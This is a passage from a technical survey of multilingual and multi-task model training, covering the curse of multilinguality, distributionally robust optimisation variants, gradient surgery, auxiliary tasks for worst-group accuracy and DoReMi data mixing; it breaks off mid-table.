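The second term is the loss due to limited capacity, which rises with the number of languages. The third is the loss due to limited data, which falls slightly as languages are added because training on one language helps with others. With 100 languages instead of one, the capacity term is 66% larger and the data term 17% smaller. A larger model shrinks the capacity term, but the term is still 66% larger with 100 languages than with one. By this formula, then, scale reduces the curse of multilinguality without fully removing it.

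According to the formula, a model needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total training tokens to cover four times as many languages without raising the loss on any of them. Each language then has 32% less text than before. Training takes about 3.8 times the compute, compared with four times for training four separate models of the original size. Sharing therefore saves little training compute, although it produces one model instead of four.

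These figures assume that training samples every language equally. Low-resource languages can reach that share only if their text is repeated, and Longpre and colleagues saw diminishing returns from repetition in Hindi and Swahili.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, question whether the number of languages is the problem. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English, and spread the rest over 25 to 400 languages. When they sampled the other languages in proportion to their data, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. With a sampling exponent of about 0.3, the English loss rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400. Losses on the other established languages rose by up to about 0.1. Foroutan and colleagues blame limited capacity and the noisy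 text of very low-resource languages, which the lower exponent repeats more often.

Stability under proportional sampling is less reassuring for rare languages than for common ones. Proportional sampling gives the added languages so small a share of training that they can hardly interfere with the others. The study also reports weighted averages over large sets of languages, which could hide poor results on the rarest.

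Another of their experiments separated the effect of interference from the effect of having less data. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, raising the English share above about 40% increased the loss on other languages. When the other languages kept 90 billion tokens and English was added on top, their loss stayed almost unchanged even at 60% English. The harm in the first case therefore came from having less text in those languages, not from the presence of English. Introducing the languages in stages did not reduce interference by the end of training.

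Two studies from 2026 also suggest that the curse of multilinguality is not inevitable. One of them, *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, proves that a model's representation space needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages to treat them all equally well. The proof shows that such representations are possible, but training may not find them, and the paper still reports a curse in real models.

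*English is Not All You Need* (2026) studied post-training, the stage in which developers teach a pretrained model to carry out tasks. Adding languages generally helped or made no difference, and low-resource languages gained most. Performance clearly declined only in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, when it learned to call software functions in more than four or five languages. The models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters showed no such decline.

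### How plain DRO fails across tasks

If training on the average loss gives poor results on rare tasks, an obvious remedy is to minimise the loss of the worst task instead. *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) applies this to meta-learning, which looks for starting parameters that adapt to a new task after a few examples. Training on the average can give arbitrarily bad results on rare or hard tasks. The worst-task version did better than the standard method on curve fitting and image classification, and its guarantee covers any new task that is a mixture of the training tasks.

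Michel and colleagues found that the same objective can fail in several ways when one model has to perform all the tasks directly. As with groups, an inherently hard task can keep most of the weight even after the model has converged on it, which stalls progress on the other tasks.

DRO also weights tasks only by their losses, so it doesn't account for transfer, such as when training on two related languages together would help both. When two tasks conflict, training on the worse one can raise the loss on the other until that task becomes the worst. The weight may then swing back and forth between them.

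Michel and colleagues illustrate the first failure with a toy problem. The model's output is a point in the plane, and the loss on each task is the squared distance to that task's target. Most targets are near (−1, 0), with one outlier at (1, 0). The output can't get within 1.25 of the outlier, so the loss there can't fall below 1.25², or about 1.56. Training on the average loss led to a point with low loss on the cluster and high loss on the outlier. DRO moved the output towards the outlier until it got stuck at the 1.25 limit.

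It stops there because moving elsewhere cannot improve the DRO objective. If we treat the cluster as one target at (−1, 0), the cluster and the outlier both have a loss of 1.56 at (0, 0.75), which is the lowest possible worst loss. But at (−0.25, 0), the outlier's loss is still 1.56 and the cluster's is only 0.56.

### Lookahead-DRO

Michel and colleagues' alternative, Lookahead-DRO, chooses weights by their predicted effect on the worst loss after the next step. It uses the first-order expansion to predict the loss on task i after a step on task j alone:

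$$L_{ij} = \ell_i(\theta) - \lambda \, \nabla \ell_i \cdot \nabla \ell_j$$

Here λ is a lookahead step size that the user has to tune. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Compute the matrix of predicted losses.
2. Find the training weights w that minimise the highest predicted loss, $\max_i \sum_j L_{ij} w_j$. If several sets of weights are equally good, choose the most even one.
3. Update the parameters using the losses weighted by w.

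Three special cases show how this differs from plain DRO:

- **Independent tasks:** If the gradients of different tasks have dot products of zero, only training on the worst task can lower its loss. For a small enough λ, the method is the same as DRO.
- **Redundant tasks:** If all the dot products are equal, the weights make no difference to the outcome. The method chooses equal weights, which is the same as training on the average.
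- **A converged worst task:** If the worst task's gradient is zero, no choice of weights changes its loss. The method again chooses equal weights, provided that the other tasks do not strongly conflict, so training on them continues.

The third case occurs in the toy problem. Once Lookahead-DRO reaches the edge of the forbidden region, it moves along the edge towards the cluster without raising the outlier's loss.

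With real data, small errors in the matrix can cause large swings in the best weights. The practical version therefore changes the weights gradually, as group DRO does. It also recomputes the dot products only every 100 or 1,000 steps, because they require a separate gradient for each task.

Michel and colleagues first tested the method on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, which they divided into 20 tasks with five classes each. With a small network, Lookahead-DRO matched DRO's worst-task accuracy and had a higher average. However, they compared each method's best combinations of average and worst-task accuracy on the test set, taken from any point in training and any settings. They tried nine combinations of settings for Lookahead-DRO, five for DRO and one for equal weighting, so Lookahead-DRO had more chances to do well. With a larger network (160 filters per layer instead of 32), the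 differences between methods largely disappeared. This fits the idea that the choice of weights matters most when tasks compete for limited capacity.

### Forty languages in one model

In the larger test, a language model was trained on 39 of the 40 languages in a benchmark, because the training data lacked the other one. English had 55 times as much text as Yoruba, the language with the least. The results are in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The excess columns give the percentage by which perplexity exceeds that of a monolingual model, which is trained on that language alone.

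| Method | Worst perplexity | Worst excess | Average perplexity | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | 135.5 | 1,170.7% | 48.7 | 358.3% |
| Sampling with exponent 0.3 | 41.2 | 213.7% | 24.0 | 130.6% |
| Equal sampling | 48.7 | 198.1% | 23.9 | 128.2% |
| DRO | 35.1 | 286.7% | 24.5 | 142.7% |
| DRO with baselines | 50.7 | 168.5% | 23.9 | 127.3% |
| Lookahead-DRO | 55.5 | 191.7% | 23.6 | 126.0% |
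| Monolingual models | 25.3 | 0% | 10.6 | 0% |

Plain DRO has the lowest worst-case perplexity of the shared models, at 35.1, but its worst excess over a monolingual model is high, at 286.7%. This can happen because some languages are harder to predict than others, whatever the model. Suppose monolingual models have perplexities of 25 on one language and 5 on another, and a shared model has 35 and 19. DRO gives more weight to the first language because its loss is higher, even though the shared model is only 40% worse than the monolingual model on that language and 280% worse on the second.

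DRO with baselines subtracts the monolingual model's loss from each language's loss, so it minimises the largest excess loss. A difference in loss is the logarithm of a ratio of perplexities. In the example, the excess losses are ln(35/25) ≈ 0.34 and ln(19/5) ≈ 1.34, so the weight moves to the second language. Each version of DRO thus has the best result on the measure it was designed to optimise. The baselines take a lot of compute because they require 39 additional models.

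Lookahead-DRO needs no extra models and has the best averages, but its lead over equal sampling is small. Its worst excess is 191.7%, against 198.1% for equal sampling, and the table has no measure of variation between runs. Its worst perplexity, 55.5, is higher than with equal sampling, although the method is meant to lower the highest loss. This may be partly because Michel and colleagues chose each model by its average validation loss.

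Changing the sampling had a much larger effect than any form of DRO. Lowering the sampling exponent from 1 to 0.3 cut the worst excess from 1,170.7% to 213.7%. But even the best average perplexity was more than twice that of the monolingual models, so reweighting recovered little of the performance lost by sharing a model.

### Gradient surgery and its critics

Another approach changes the gradients. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, argue that conflicting gradients do the most harm when one is much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the update, and the curvature makes a first-order estimate overstate the gain on the dominant task and understate the damage to the other.

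Their method, PCGrad, checks whether two task gradients have a negative dot product. If they do, it removes from each the part that opposes the other:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j$$

With more than two tasks, it repeats this for every pair in random order, then adds up the results.

In the earlier example, the weighted gradients have lengths of 0.98 and 0.02. PCGrad turns the rise of 0.078λ in the rare task's loss into a fall of about 0.020λ, and the common task's loss falls by only slightly less, 0.970λ instead of 0.978λ. In this case PCGrad is a form of automatic reweighting, because ordinary training would produce the same update if the rare task's weight were about 0.118 instead of 0.02 and the common task's weight barely changed.

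If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad removes both completely and training stops. A model with limited capacity ends up in this situation, so PCGrad cannot make up for a lack of capacity. Yu and colleagues prove that with two tasks and convex losses, PCGrad reaches either the lowest total loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse in general.

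Yu and colleagues reported gains of more than 30 percentage points in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested whether such gains remain when the baseline, which simply adds up the task losses, is well tuned. They compared this baseline with PCGrad and several other specialised optimisers on three image datasets and two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks, one with 10 tasks and one with 50.

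None of the specialised methods consistently beat training on the sum of the losses. On CelebA, with 40 facial attributes as the tasks, each pass through the data took about 35 times as long with PCGrad as with the summed loss. On the 50 robot-arm tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the summed loss and more than a week with PCGrad. Kurin and colleagues think the earlier results understated how well the summed loss performs, partly because the rewards for different tasks were on different scales.

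They also explain why the specialised methods sometimes appear to help. Without regularisation, the model trained on the summed loss quickly reached near-zero training loss on every CelebA task and then overfitted. The specialised methods delayed overfitting, much as a penalty on large weights does, and the summed loss matched them with early stopping alone. As with group DRO, the difficulty was performing well on new data rather than fitting the training data.

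Xin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022). According to Kurin and colleagues' summary, Xin's group argues that tuning fixed task weights is enough to match the specialised optimisers.

We can conclude little about rare tasks from this evidence. Kurin and colleagues compared accuracy averaged over the tasks on CelebA, where every image has a label for every task, so no task has less data than another. A method could improve accuracy on the worst task without changing the average much, and fixed weights tuned for the average could leave accuracy low on a rare task.

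### Weighting tasks by distance from convergence

Noisy labels cause the same problem for tasks as for groups, because DRO keeps giving weight to a task whose loss can't fall. He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks*, weight tasks by their excess loss and estimate it without training a separate model for each task. They approximate the loss near the current parameters by a quadratic curve. For a gradient g and a matrix of curvatures H, the distance down to the bottom of that curve is

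$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g^\top H^{-1} g.$$

For example, suppose the loss on a noisy task is 0.69 + 2(θ − 1)², and θ is currently 1.1. The gradient is 0.4 and the curvature is 4, so the estimated excess is 0.02, which matches the true excess. The calculation does not use the 0.69, which training cannot remove.

Computing the true curvatures takes too much computation for a large network, so He and colleagues replace each parameter's curvature with the square root of the sum of its squared past gradients. They multiply each task's weight by the exponential of its estimated excess, much as group DRO does with the loss. If tasks use different kinds of loss, they first divide each excess by its initial value.

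He and colleagues report that the method outperforms other adaptive weighting methods when some tasks have noisy labels, even if the noise is extreme. But the estimate can be misleading. If a parameter's gradient has had the same size |g| for t steps, it contributes |g|/√t to the estimate (omitting the factor of ½, as He and colleagues do), whatever the true curvature is. A task stuck on a flat part of the loss surface would appear to have converged even if a much lower loss were possible elsewhere.

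### Robust multi-task reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a method can change how much data the agent collects on each task. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, argue that equal sampling wastes experience on easy tasks. Their method, DRATS, sets a target for the return, which is the total reward in an attempt at the task. It then measures how far the agent falls short on each task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and samples tasks with probabilities that move gradually towards

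$$q_i \propto \exp(\eta \, g_i),$$

where g_i is the shortfall and η controls how strongly the method favours the worst tasks. With η = 2 and shortfalls of 0.9 and 0.1, the probabilities would be about 83% and 17%. Every task keeps a minimum probability so that the agent doesn't forget it.

The target has the same role as the baseline in excess loss. Corrado and colleagues set it to the highest return seen so far, which may be too low if the agent is stuck. For the robot-arm tasks, they therefore start with the highest possible return and switch to the highest observed return once the agent succeeds in more than half its attempts. An impossible task would then keep a large shortfall and continue to receive extra samples, which is a milder version of DRO's original problem.

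The experiments compared DRATS with equal sampling and other ways of choosing tasks. On six simulated walking and swimming bodies, only DRATS learned both of the hardest, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. It used 40–70% of its samples on the ant for the first 50 million steps. The other methods used about 30% for most of training and made no progress on the ant. DRATS also had the highest average return on the sets of 10 and 50 robot-arm tasks, mainly because it did better on the hardest tasks. A rival method that dropped tasks once the agent had solved them did badly because the agent forgot them and had to relearn them.

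In a smaller experiment, Corrado and colleagues trained agents on four navigation tasks, once with a shared network and once with a separate network for each task. DRATS learned fastest in both cases. Tasks with separate networks can't interfere with each other, so the gain there must have come from better use of the data. In another test, collecting more data on the worst tasks worked better than collecting equal amounts for every task and giving the worst ones more weight. However, these tasks were hard rather than rare, and a simulator can supply new experience indefinitely. Giving more weight to a language with only a million tokens of text just repeats the same text.

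## Multi-task experiments in which the worst group gains

In Michel and colleagues' experiments, performance on every language mattered, and improving one could make another worse. In other multi-task experiments, the developer cares about a single "end task" and adds an auxiliary task only to improve the shared features. Performance on the auxiliary task doesn't matter, so the developer can give it whatever weight suits the end task. Several experiments of this kind have raised accuracy on the worst group or on atypical inputs.

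### Reconstruction as an auxiliary task

Kulkarni and colleagues combine the end task with reconstruction, in which the model has to restore an input from a damaged copy. Their reasons come from the toy dataset described earlier, where a linear classifier prefers the less noisy spurious feature (variance 0.1) to the core feature (variance 0.6). Reconstruction has the opposite preference. If the damage is random noise with variance σ²_noise, the best linear reconstruction of feature i multiplies its noisy value by

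$$w_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

where σ_i² is the feature's variance and μ_i² is the square of its mean, which is 1 for both features. With a noise variance of 1, the multipliers are 0.62 for the core feature and 0.52 for the spurious one. Keeping the core feature cuts its squared error from 1.6 to 0.62, a saving of 0.98, while keeping the spurious feature saves only 0.58. A model with room for just one of them should therefore keep the core feature.

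A model with enough capacity can keep both features, and the end task can still use the spurious one. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore restrict the shared layer. In the toy model, this layer has one weight per feature, and they fix the sum of the weights' absolute values at 0.1 (tight) or 10 (loose). Worst-group accuracy was as follows.

| Training | Tight shared layer | Loose shared layer |
|---|---|---|
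| End task only | 64.2% | 48.3% |
| End task and reconstruction | 94.0% | 0.0% |

With the loose layer, adding reconstruction was worse than useless, as the classifier got an entire group wrong.

The worst-group accuracy of 94.0% is higher than it should be. With these features, no linear classifier has an expected worst-group accuracy above about 90%, and chance is unlikely to raise the measured accuracy of all four groups by that much on a balanced test set of 1,000 points. The data or settings probably differed somewhat from the paper's description, but the gap between 94.0% and 64.2% is too large for this to change the conclusion.

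### Small gains on real data

For real data, Kulkarni and colleagues used BERT and a pretrained vision transformer. The auxiliary task was each network's pretraining task, filling in hidden words or hidden patches of an image, and it used only the end task's training data. No single weight in a deep network corresponds to the core feature, so they penalised the size of the shared features instead. The total loss is the end task's loss, plus a constant times the reconstruction loss, plus another constant times the sum of the absolute values of the shared features for both tasks.

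The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over repeated runs. Every method used group labels for validation, but only group DRO used them for training. The CivilComments and MultiNLI figures for ERM, JTT and group DRO are the results from Idrissi and colleagues given earlier. Bitrate-constrained DRO is a version of DRO that works without groups and allows the opponent to reweight examples using only simple rules.

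| Method | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 85.4 ± 1.4 |
| JTT | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 85.9 ± 2.5 |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO | 68.9 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.8 | 86.7 ± 1.3 |
| Reconstruction with penalty | 68.2 ± 3.2 | 69.7 ± 1.5 | 87.5 ± 2.7 |
| Group DRO | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 93.9 ± 0.7 |

The only large gain is 6.9 points over ERM on CivilComments, and JTT gained nearly as much. The other gains over ERM and JTT are about two points or less, which is often within the spread between runs. Group DRO was still ahead of the multi-task method by 8.3 points on MultiNLI and 6.4 on Waterbirds. One advantage of the multi-task method is that it did not reduce average accuracy, which on Waterbirds was 95.4%, compared with 94.1% for ERM.

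Kulkarni and colleagues also chose models by average accuracy, without any group labels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was then 80.1% for ERM and 83.3% for reconstruction with the penalty. On a 5% sample of CivilComments, it was 51.6% for ERM, 53.7% for reconstruction with the penalty and 58.3% for reconstruction without it. The standard deviations were between 3 and 7 points, so these rankings are uncertain. Using group labels for validation raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on the CivilComments sample from 51.6% to 67.4%, a much larger gain than the auxiliary task produced.

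The effect of the penalty also does not match the toy model very well. Across the settings tried, a stronger penalty tended to go with higher worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds images (rank correlation 0.41) but lower worst-group accuracy on the sample of CivilComments comments (−0.30).

### Why reconstruction might help with photographs

The toy model assumes that the core feature varies more than the spurious one. In photographs the reverse may be true. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, split a set of small photographs into components by how much of the variation between pixels each one explained. A network trained on the top components, which explained 90% of the variation, classified 45% of test images correctly, compared with 55% for a network trained on the bottom components, which explained 20%.

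Backgrounds made this mismatch worse. In Waterbirds the misleading background fills much of the image, so plain reconstruction could well favour it. Balestriero and LeCun prove that hiding parts of the image can reduce the mismatch, whereas adding Gaussian noise does not. Kulkarni and colleagues added Gaussian noise in the toy model but hid patches of the Waterbirds images, so the two gains probably have different causes.

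Pretraining seems essential. When Kulkarni and colleagues started from random weights, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 10.1% for ERM, 12.0% for reconstruction with the penalty and 49.9% for JTT. They suggest that a few thousand images are too few to learn reconstruction from scratch, and a model that can't do the auxiliary task gains nothing from it. But average accuracy was only 53% to 56%, so none of these models had learned much about birds. On the CivilComments sample, the networks without pretraining did better, with 54.0% for ERM, 56.2% for reconstruction and 58.7% for JTT.

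The auxiliary task also has to suit the network. BERT was pretrained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. When Kulkarni and colleagues used this as the auxiliary task, worst-group accuracy on the CivilComments sample was 69.4%. When they had BERT predict the next word instead, it was 67.3%, no better than ERM's 67.4%.

### Learning from a few counterexamples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, looked more closely at what pretraining contributes. Besides negation words, MultiNLI has a spurious correlation with word overlap, since a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. Only 727 of the 393,000 training pairs are clear counterexamples, in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the second does not follow. The HANS test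 set contains many such pairs. For example, "the judge who met the lawyer left" does not imply "the lawyer left".

BERT scored 49.9% on HANS without pretraining, no better than guessing, and 62.5% with it. RoBERTa, a similar network pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 74.1%. To test whether these models had learned the right rule in pretraining or from the few counterexamples, Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailment pairs with the highest word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most pretrained models scored close to chance. Removing the same number of random pairs did not do this. Pretraining had evidently helped the models learn from rare counterexamples, but the models still needed those examples in the training data.

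The counterexamples also took longer to learn. Average accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about five passes through the data, but accuracy on pairs with high overlap kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping early based on average accuracy would have left accuracy lower on the minority examples, as it did for ERM on CelebA.

Pretraining helped much less on PAWS, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing when they contain the same words in a different order. All the pretrained models scored below 50%. Their training data had only 247 counterexamples, and the pattern is harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS.

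Tu and colleagues then added other sentence-comparison datasets as auxiliary tasks, each with its own output head. These are the accuracies on the two tests.

| Network and test | End task only | With auxiliary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, HANS | 62.5% | 68.2% |
| RoBERTa, HANS | 74.1% | 72.8% |
| BERT, PAWS | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| RoBERTa, PAWS | 42.6% | 51.7% |

The gains on PAWS are large but only bring the models to about the level of guessing. The gain for BERT on HANS is less certain than it looks, because the paper gives the standard deviation of the 62.5% result as 0.2 points in one table and 3.4 in another. With the larger figure, the improvement would not be significant at the reported level of 0.001.

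The auxiliary data seem to have helped the models learn from the end task's own counterexamples. Removing 228 counterexamples from the PAWS model's main training set, which has 364,000 pairs, lowered its accuracy from 45.9% to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs instead lowered it only to 44.3%. Counterexamples in the auxiliary data mattered little. The HANS results fit this explanation. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MultiNLI are of one type, and BERT's accuracy on that type rose from 75.8% to 89.5%, while its accuracy on each of the other two types rose by less than three points.

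Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) reach a compatible conclusion in a broader study, *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*: pretraining can help a model handle unfamiliar kinds of input, but it generally does not correct a bias in the training data. They found that fine-tuning on a very small dataset without the bias could give a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large, varied dataset that had it.

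### Auxiliary tasks that add spurious features

Training on a second task can also lead a model to learn the wrong features. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a model trained to recognise cows and to classify scenery. Classifying scenery requires background features, so the shared body must learn them. If most cows in the training photographs stand in pastures, the head that recognises cows can also use these features.

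When the labels of two tasks are correlated in training, the best predictor for each task provably gives some weight to the other task's features, even if the tasks have no features in common. For example, if two yes-or-no labels agree in 90% of the training data, knowing one gives odds of 9 to 1 that the other is the same. Relying on the other task's features makes the predictor fail when the correlation changes.

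Hu, Zhao and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and on images of two handwritten digits side by side, using a correlation that differed between training and validation. On the synthetic data, joint training raised training accuracy from 93.1% to 93.6% but lowered validation accuracy from 90.6% to 88.2%. The share of the model's sensitivity that came from irrelevant features rose from 13% to 25%. On the digit images, joint training lowered validation accuracy from 87.4% to 84.6%, and the model for the right-hand digit relied more on pixels from the left.

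The joint models fitted their training data slightly better than the separate ones, so a lack of capacity can't explain the harm. Chai et al. (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Multi-Task Learning*, propose fine-tuning each task's head to ignore information about the tasks that mislead it, and report better generalisation on six benchmarks.

### The dispute over adversarial inputs

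An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change calculated to cause an error. Such inputs are atypical by design and belong to no minority group, so results on them are only indirect evidence about worst groups. But research on them has produced the most direct dispute about whether extra tasks make a model more robust.

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, begin with an attack on all of a model's tasks at once. The attacker follows the gradient of the average loss with respect to the input. If the gradients of different tasks point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel out. For M tasks whose gradients all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the model's vulnerability is proportional to

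$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (M-1)\rho}{M}}.$$

With four tasks this is 0.50 if ρ is 0 and 0.79 if ρ is 0.5. It never falls below √ρ, however many tasks there are.

An attacker who targets one task avoids this cancellation, so the theorem doesn't cover that case. Mao and colleagues tested that case on Taskonomy, a set of indoor photographs with labels for tasks such as estimating depth and finding edges. They paired each of 11 main tasks with each of the other ten as an auxiliary. Of the 110 models, 90 did better under attack than a model trained on the main task alone, and the average relative improvement was 10.2%. Seventy did better on normal images, by an average of 4.7%.

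In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 935 models and a wider range of attacks. They confirmed the benefit for attacks that limit the overall size of the change, but found no reliable benefit when the limit applied to each pixel separately. The advantage also disappeared when attacks could change a pixel by more than 4 levels out of 255, the limit Mao and colleagues had used for their 110 models. With larger networks, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts to an attack on one task.

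Task weights explain part of the disagreement. Mao and colleagues gave auxiliary tasks a weight of 0.1 or 0.01, while Ghamizi and colleagues began with equal weights. When the main task was labelling each pixel with a type of object, an attack raised the single-task model's error by 82%. The error rose by 86% to 97% with an equally weighted auxiliary task, but by only 52% to 58% with tuned weights. A stronger attack, which adapts its step size, raised the error by about 90% in every case, so tuning the weights had made the simpler attack less effective without making the model robust.

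Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the choice of auxiliary task matters more than the number of tasks. They write that every main task had at least one auxiliary that made it less vulnerable to the stronger attacks. But in their figures, all four auxiliaries made one of the edge-finding tasks more vulnerable to the attack with adaptive steps.

Well-chosen auxiliary tasks may still help when combined with adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data. *GAT* (2023) describes a method that selects tasks for this combination, and reports that it raised a ranking score on attacked chest X-rays from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 83%.

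### Serving one task or many

The helpful cases above have one end task and an auxiliary task chosen to help it, whereas the harmful cases in the previous section mostly have many tasks competing for one model. *Unprejudiced Training Auxiliary Tasks Makes Primary Better* (2024) tests both setups on the 20 tasks of CIFAR-100, so they can be compared directly. It uses Auto-λ, a method that adjusts the task weights during training, in both setups. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five tasks on which separate models did worst, and over all 20.

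| Training | Five weakest tasks | All 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 69.4% | 82.3% |
| All tasks together, equal weights | 71.3% | 81.5% |
| All tasks together, Auto-λ | 71.9% | 83.9% |
| One end task, the rest auxiliary, Auto-λ | 74.3% | 84.9% |
| One end task, the rest auxiliary, the paper's method | 75.0% | 86.9% |

Even with equal weights, sharing raised the weakest five tasks by 1.9 points on average and lowered the other fifteen by about 1.8. Under Auto-λ, training for one end task at a time, with the other tasks as auxiliaries, added another 2.4 points for the weakest five, but this requires a separate training run for each end task. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images for every class, so these tasks are hard rather than rare, and the result may not carry over to tasks with little data.

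Competition for capacity remains a problem in recent work. *RobuMTL* (2026), which studies vision models for bad weather, attributes the lower accuracy of existing multi-task models to the need to fit both clean and degraded images. *U-Fair* (2025) found that multi-task training generally helped to detect depression on one dataset but did worse than single-task training on a harder one. The paper suggests that the model relied on the easier tasks at the expense of the others.

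Even with a single end task, an auxiliary task helps only if it encourages the model to learn the right features. Multi-task learning is promising when a rare outcome has a common, closely related signal. For instance, few people who see an online advert buy anything, but many more click on it, so clicks can provide much of the data for learning shared features. Yet *MTL-MHOL* (2026), which is about predicting such purchases, reports that only 20 of 34 studies found multi-task models better than single-task ones, with mixed results in the rest. It also notes that no general method exists for choosing auxiliary tasks safely.

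*Task Modeling* predicts which auxiliary tasks will help with an end task. It trains models on random subsets of the available tasks, then fits a linear formula that predicts the end-task result from the subset used. On tabular data with 50 tasks, choosing auxiliary tasks this way raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.03% over earlier methods on six end tasks.

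## Group-robust training of large language models

To use group DRO on a language model, a developer must first decide what counts as a group. During pretraining, the groups are usually topics or sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub. In later training, they may be levels of difficulty, populations of annotators or categories of output.

### Topics as groups

Adding training text on other subjects can make a language model worse at the target subject. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained a model on Yelp reviews alone and got a perplexity of 32 on reviews. The perplexity rose to 43 when they trained on 10% reviews and 90% news sentences.

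CVaR over single sentences would not solve this, because the sentences with the highest losses include ungrammatical ones. Oren and colleagues instead sorted sentences into topics automatically and let the opponent change only the topic proportions. A topic's share could rise to at most 1/α times its share of the training data, so with α = 0.2 a topic with 10% of the data could reach 50%.

Long news stories are harder to predict than reviews, so using the raw loss put nearly all the weight on the news stories. Oren and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline from each topic's loss to get an excess loss. The baseline came from a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one. Such a model is far weaker than a neural network, but only the differences between baselines need to be right, because adding the same constant to every baseline does not change which topic has the largest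 excess loss. The method could still neglect a topic where context from further back is unusually helpful, because the bigram baseline would be too high for that topic.

The method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, which reversed half of the increase caused by including news in the training data. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from another website, which were not in the training data.

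### Setting data proportions with a small model

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to decide how much text from each source a large model should train on. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference model.
3. Average the group weights over all steps of the proxy's training, and train the large model on data sampled in those proportions.

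The excess loss of a source is the average over its tokens of

$$\max\{\ell_{\text{proxy}} - \ell_{\text{ref}},\, 0\}.$$

The cut-off at zero keeps the loss non-negative, as the optimiser requires, but it also prevents tokens on which the proxy does better from offsetting those on which it does worse. If the proxy is worse by 1 on one token and better by 1 on the next, the source's average excess is 0.5 rather than 0.

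The large model uses only the mixture weights from the second step, and they stay fixed during training. Training a neural network with fixed weights is not guaranteed to match DRO, and here the proxy had 280 million parameters and the final model 8 billion.

On the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, the weights rose for all eight sources that each made up less than 1% of the default mixture, from 3.9% to 12.6% in total. Every larger source lost weight except Pile-CC, a general collection of web pages, which rose from 11% to 61%. ArXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%.

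The final model nevertheless had a lower perplexity on every source, including ArXiv, than a model trained on the default mixture. Its average accuracy on five downstream tasks was 6.5 points higher. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable or very random text, while text in between helps it with everything else. The two small models took 8% as much compute as the large one.

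The weights depended on the proxy model's size. Increasing it from 280 million to 1 billion parameters shifted weight towards a different web source, OpenWebText. On another dataset with fewer sources, one round of DoReMi gave about the same accuracy as equal weights. A second round, starting from the first round's weights, matched the accuracy of weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

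### Later judgements of data mixing

Later papers mostly use DoReMi as a baseline to improve on. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) changes the proportions of the data sources while the large model trains, and reports better efficiency than fixed mixtures. DoReMi had also increased the three sources that this method increased most, and reduced the three it reduced most. The accuracy comparison between the two is not very informative, because the DoReMi model scored 27.6% on MMLU, a four-option exam where guessing gives 25%.

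*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) is less favourable to DoReMi. It compares two versions of the method, one with reference weights proportional to source size and one with equal weights, against the mixture used for OLMo, an open language model. These are the losses at the largest compute budget (lower is better).

| Mixture | Science questions (ARC) | Translation (Flores) | Mathematics (MATH) | Programming (MBPP) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
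|---|---|---|---|---|---|
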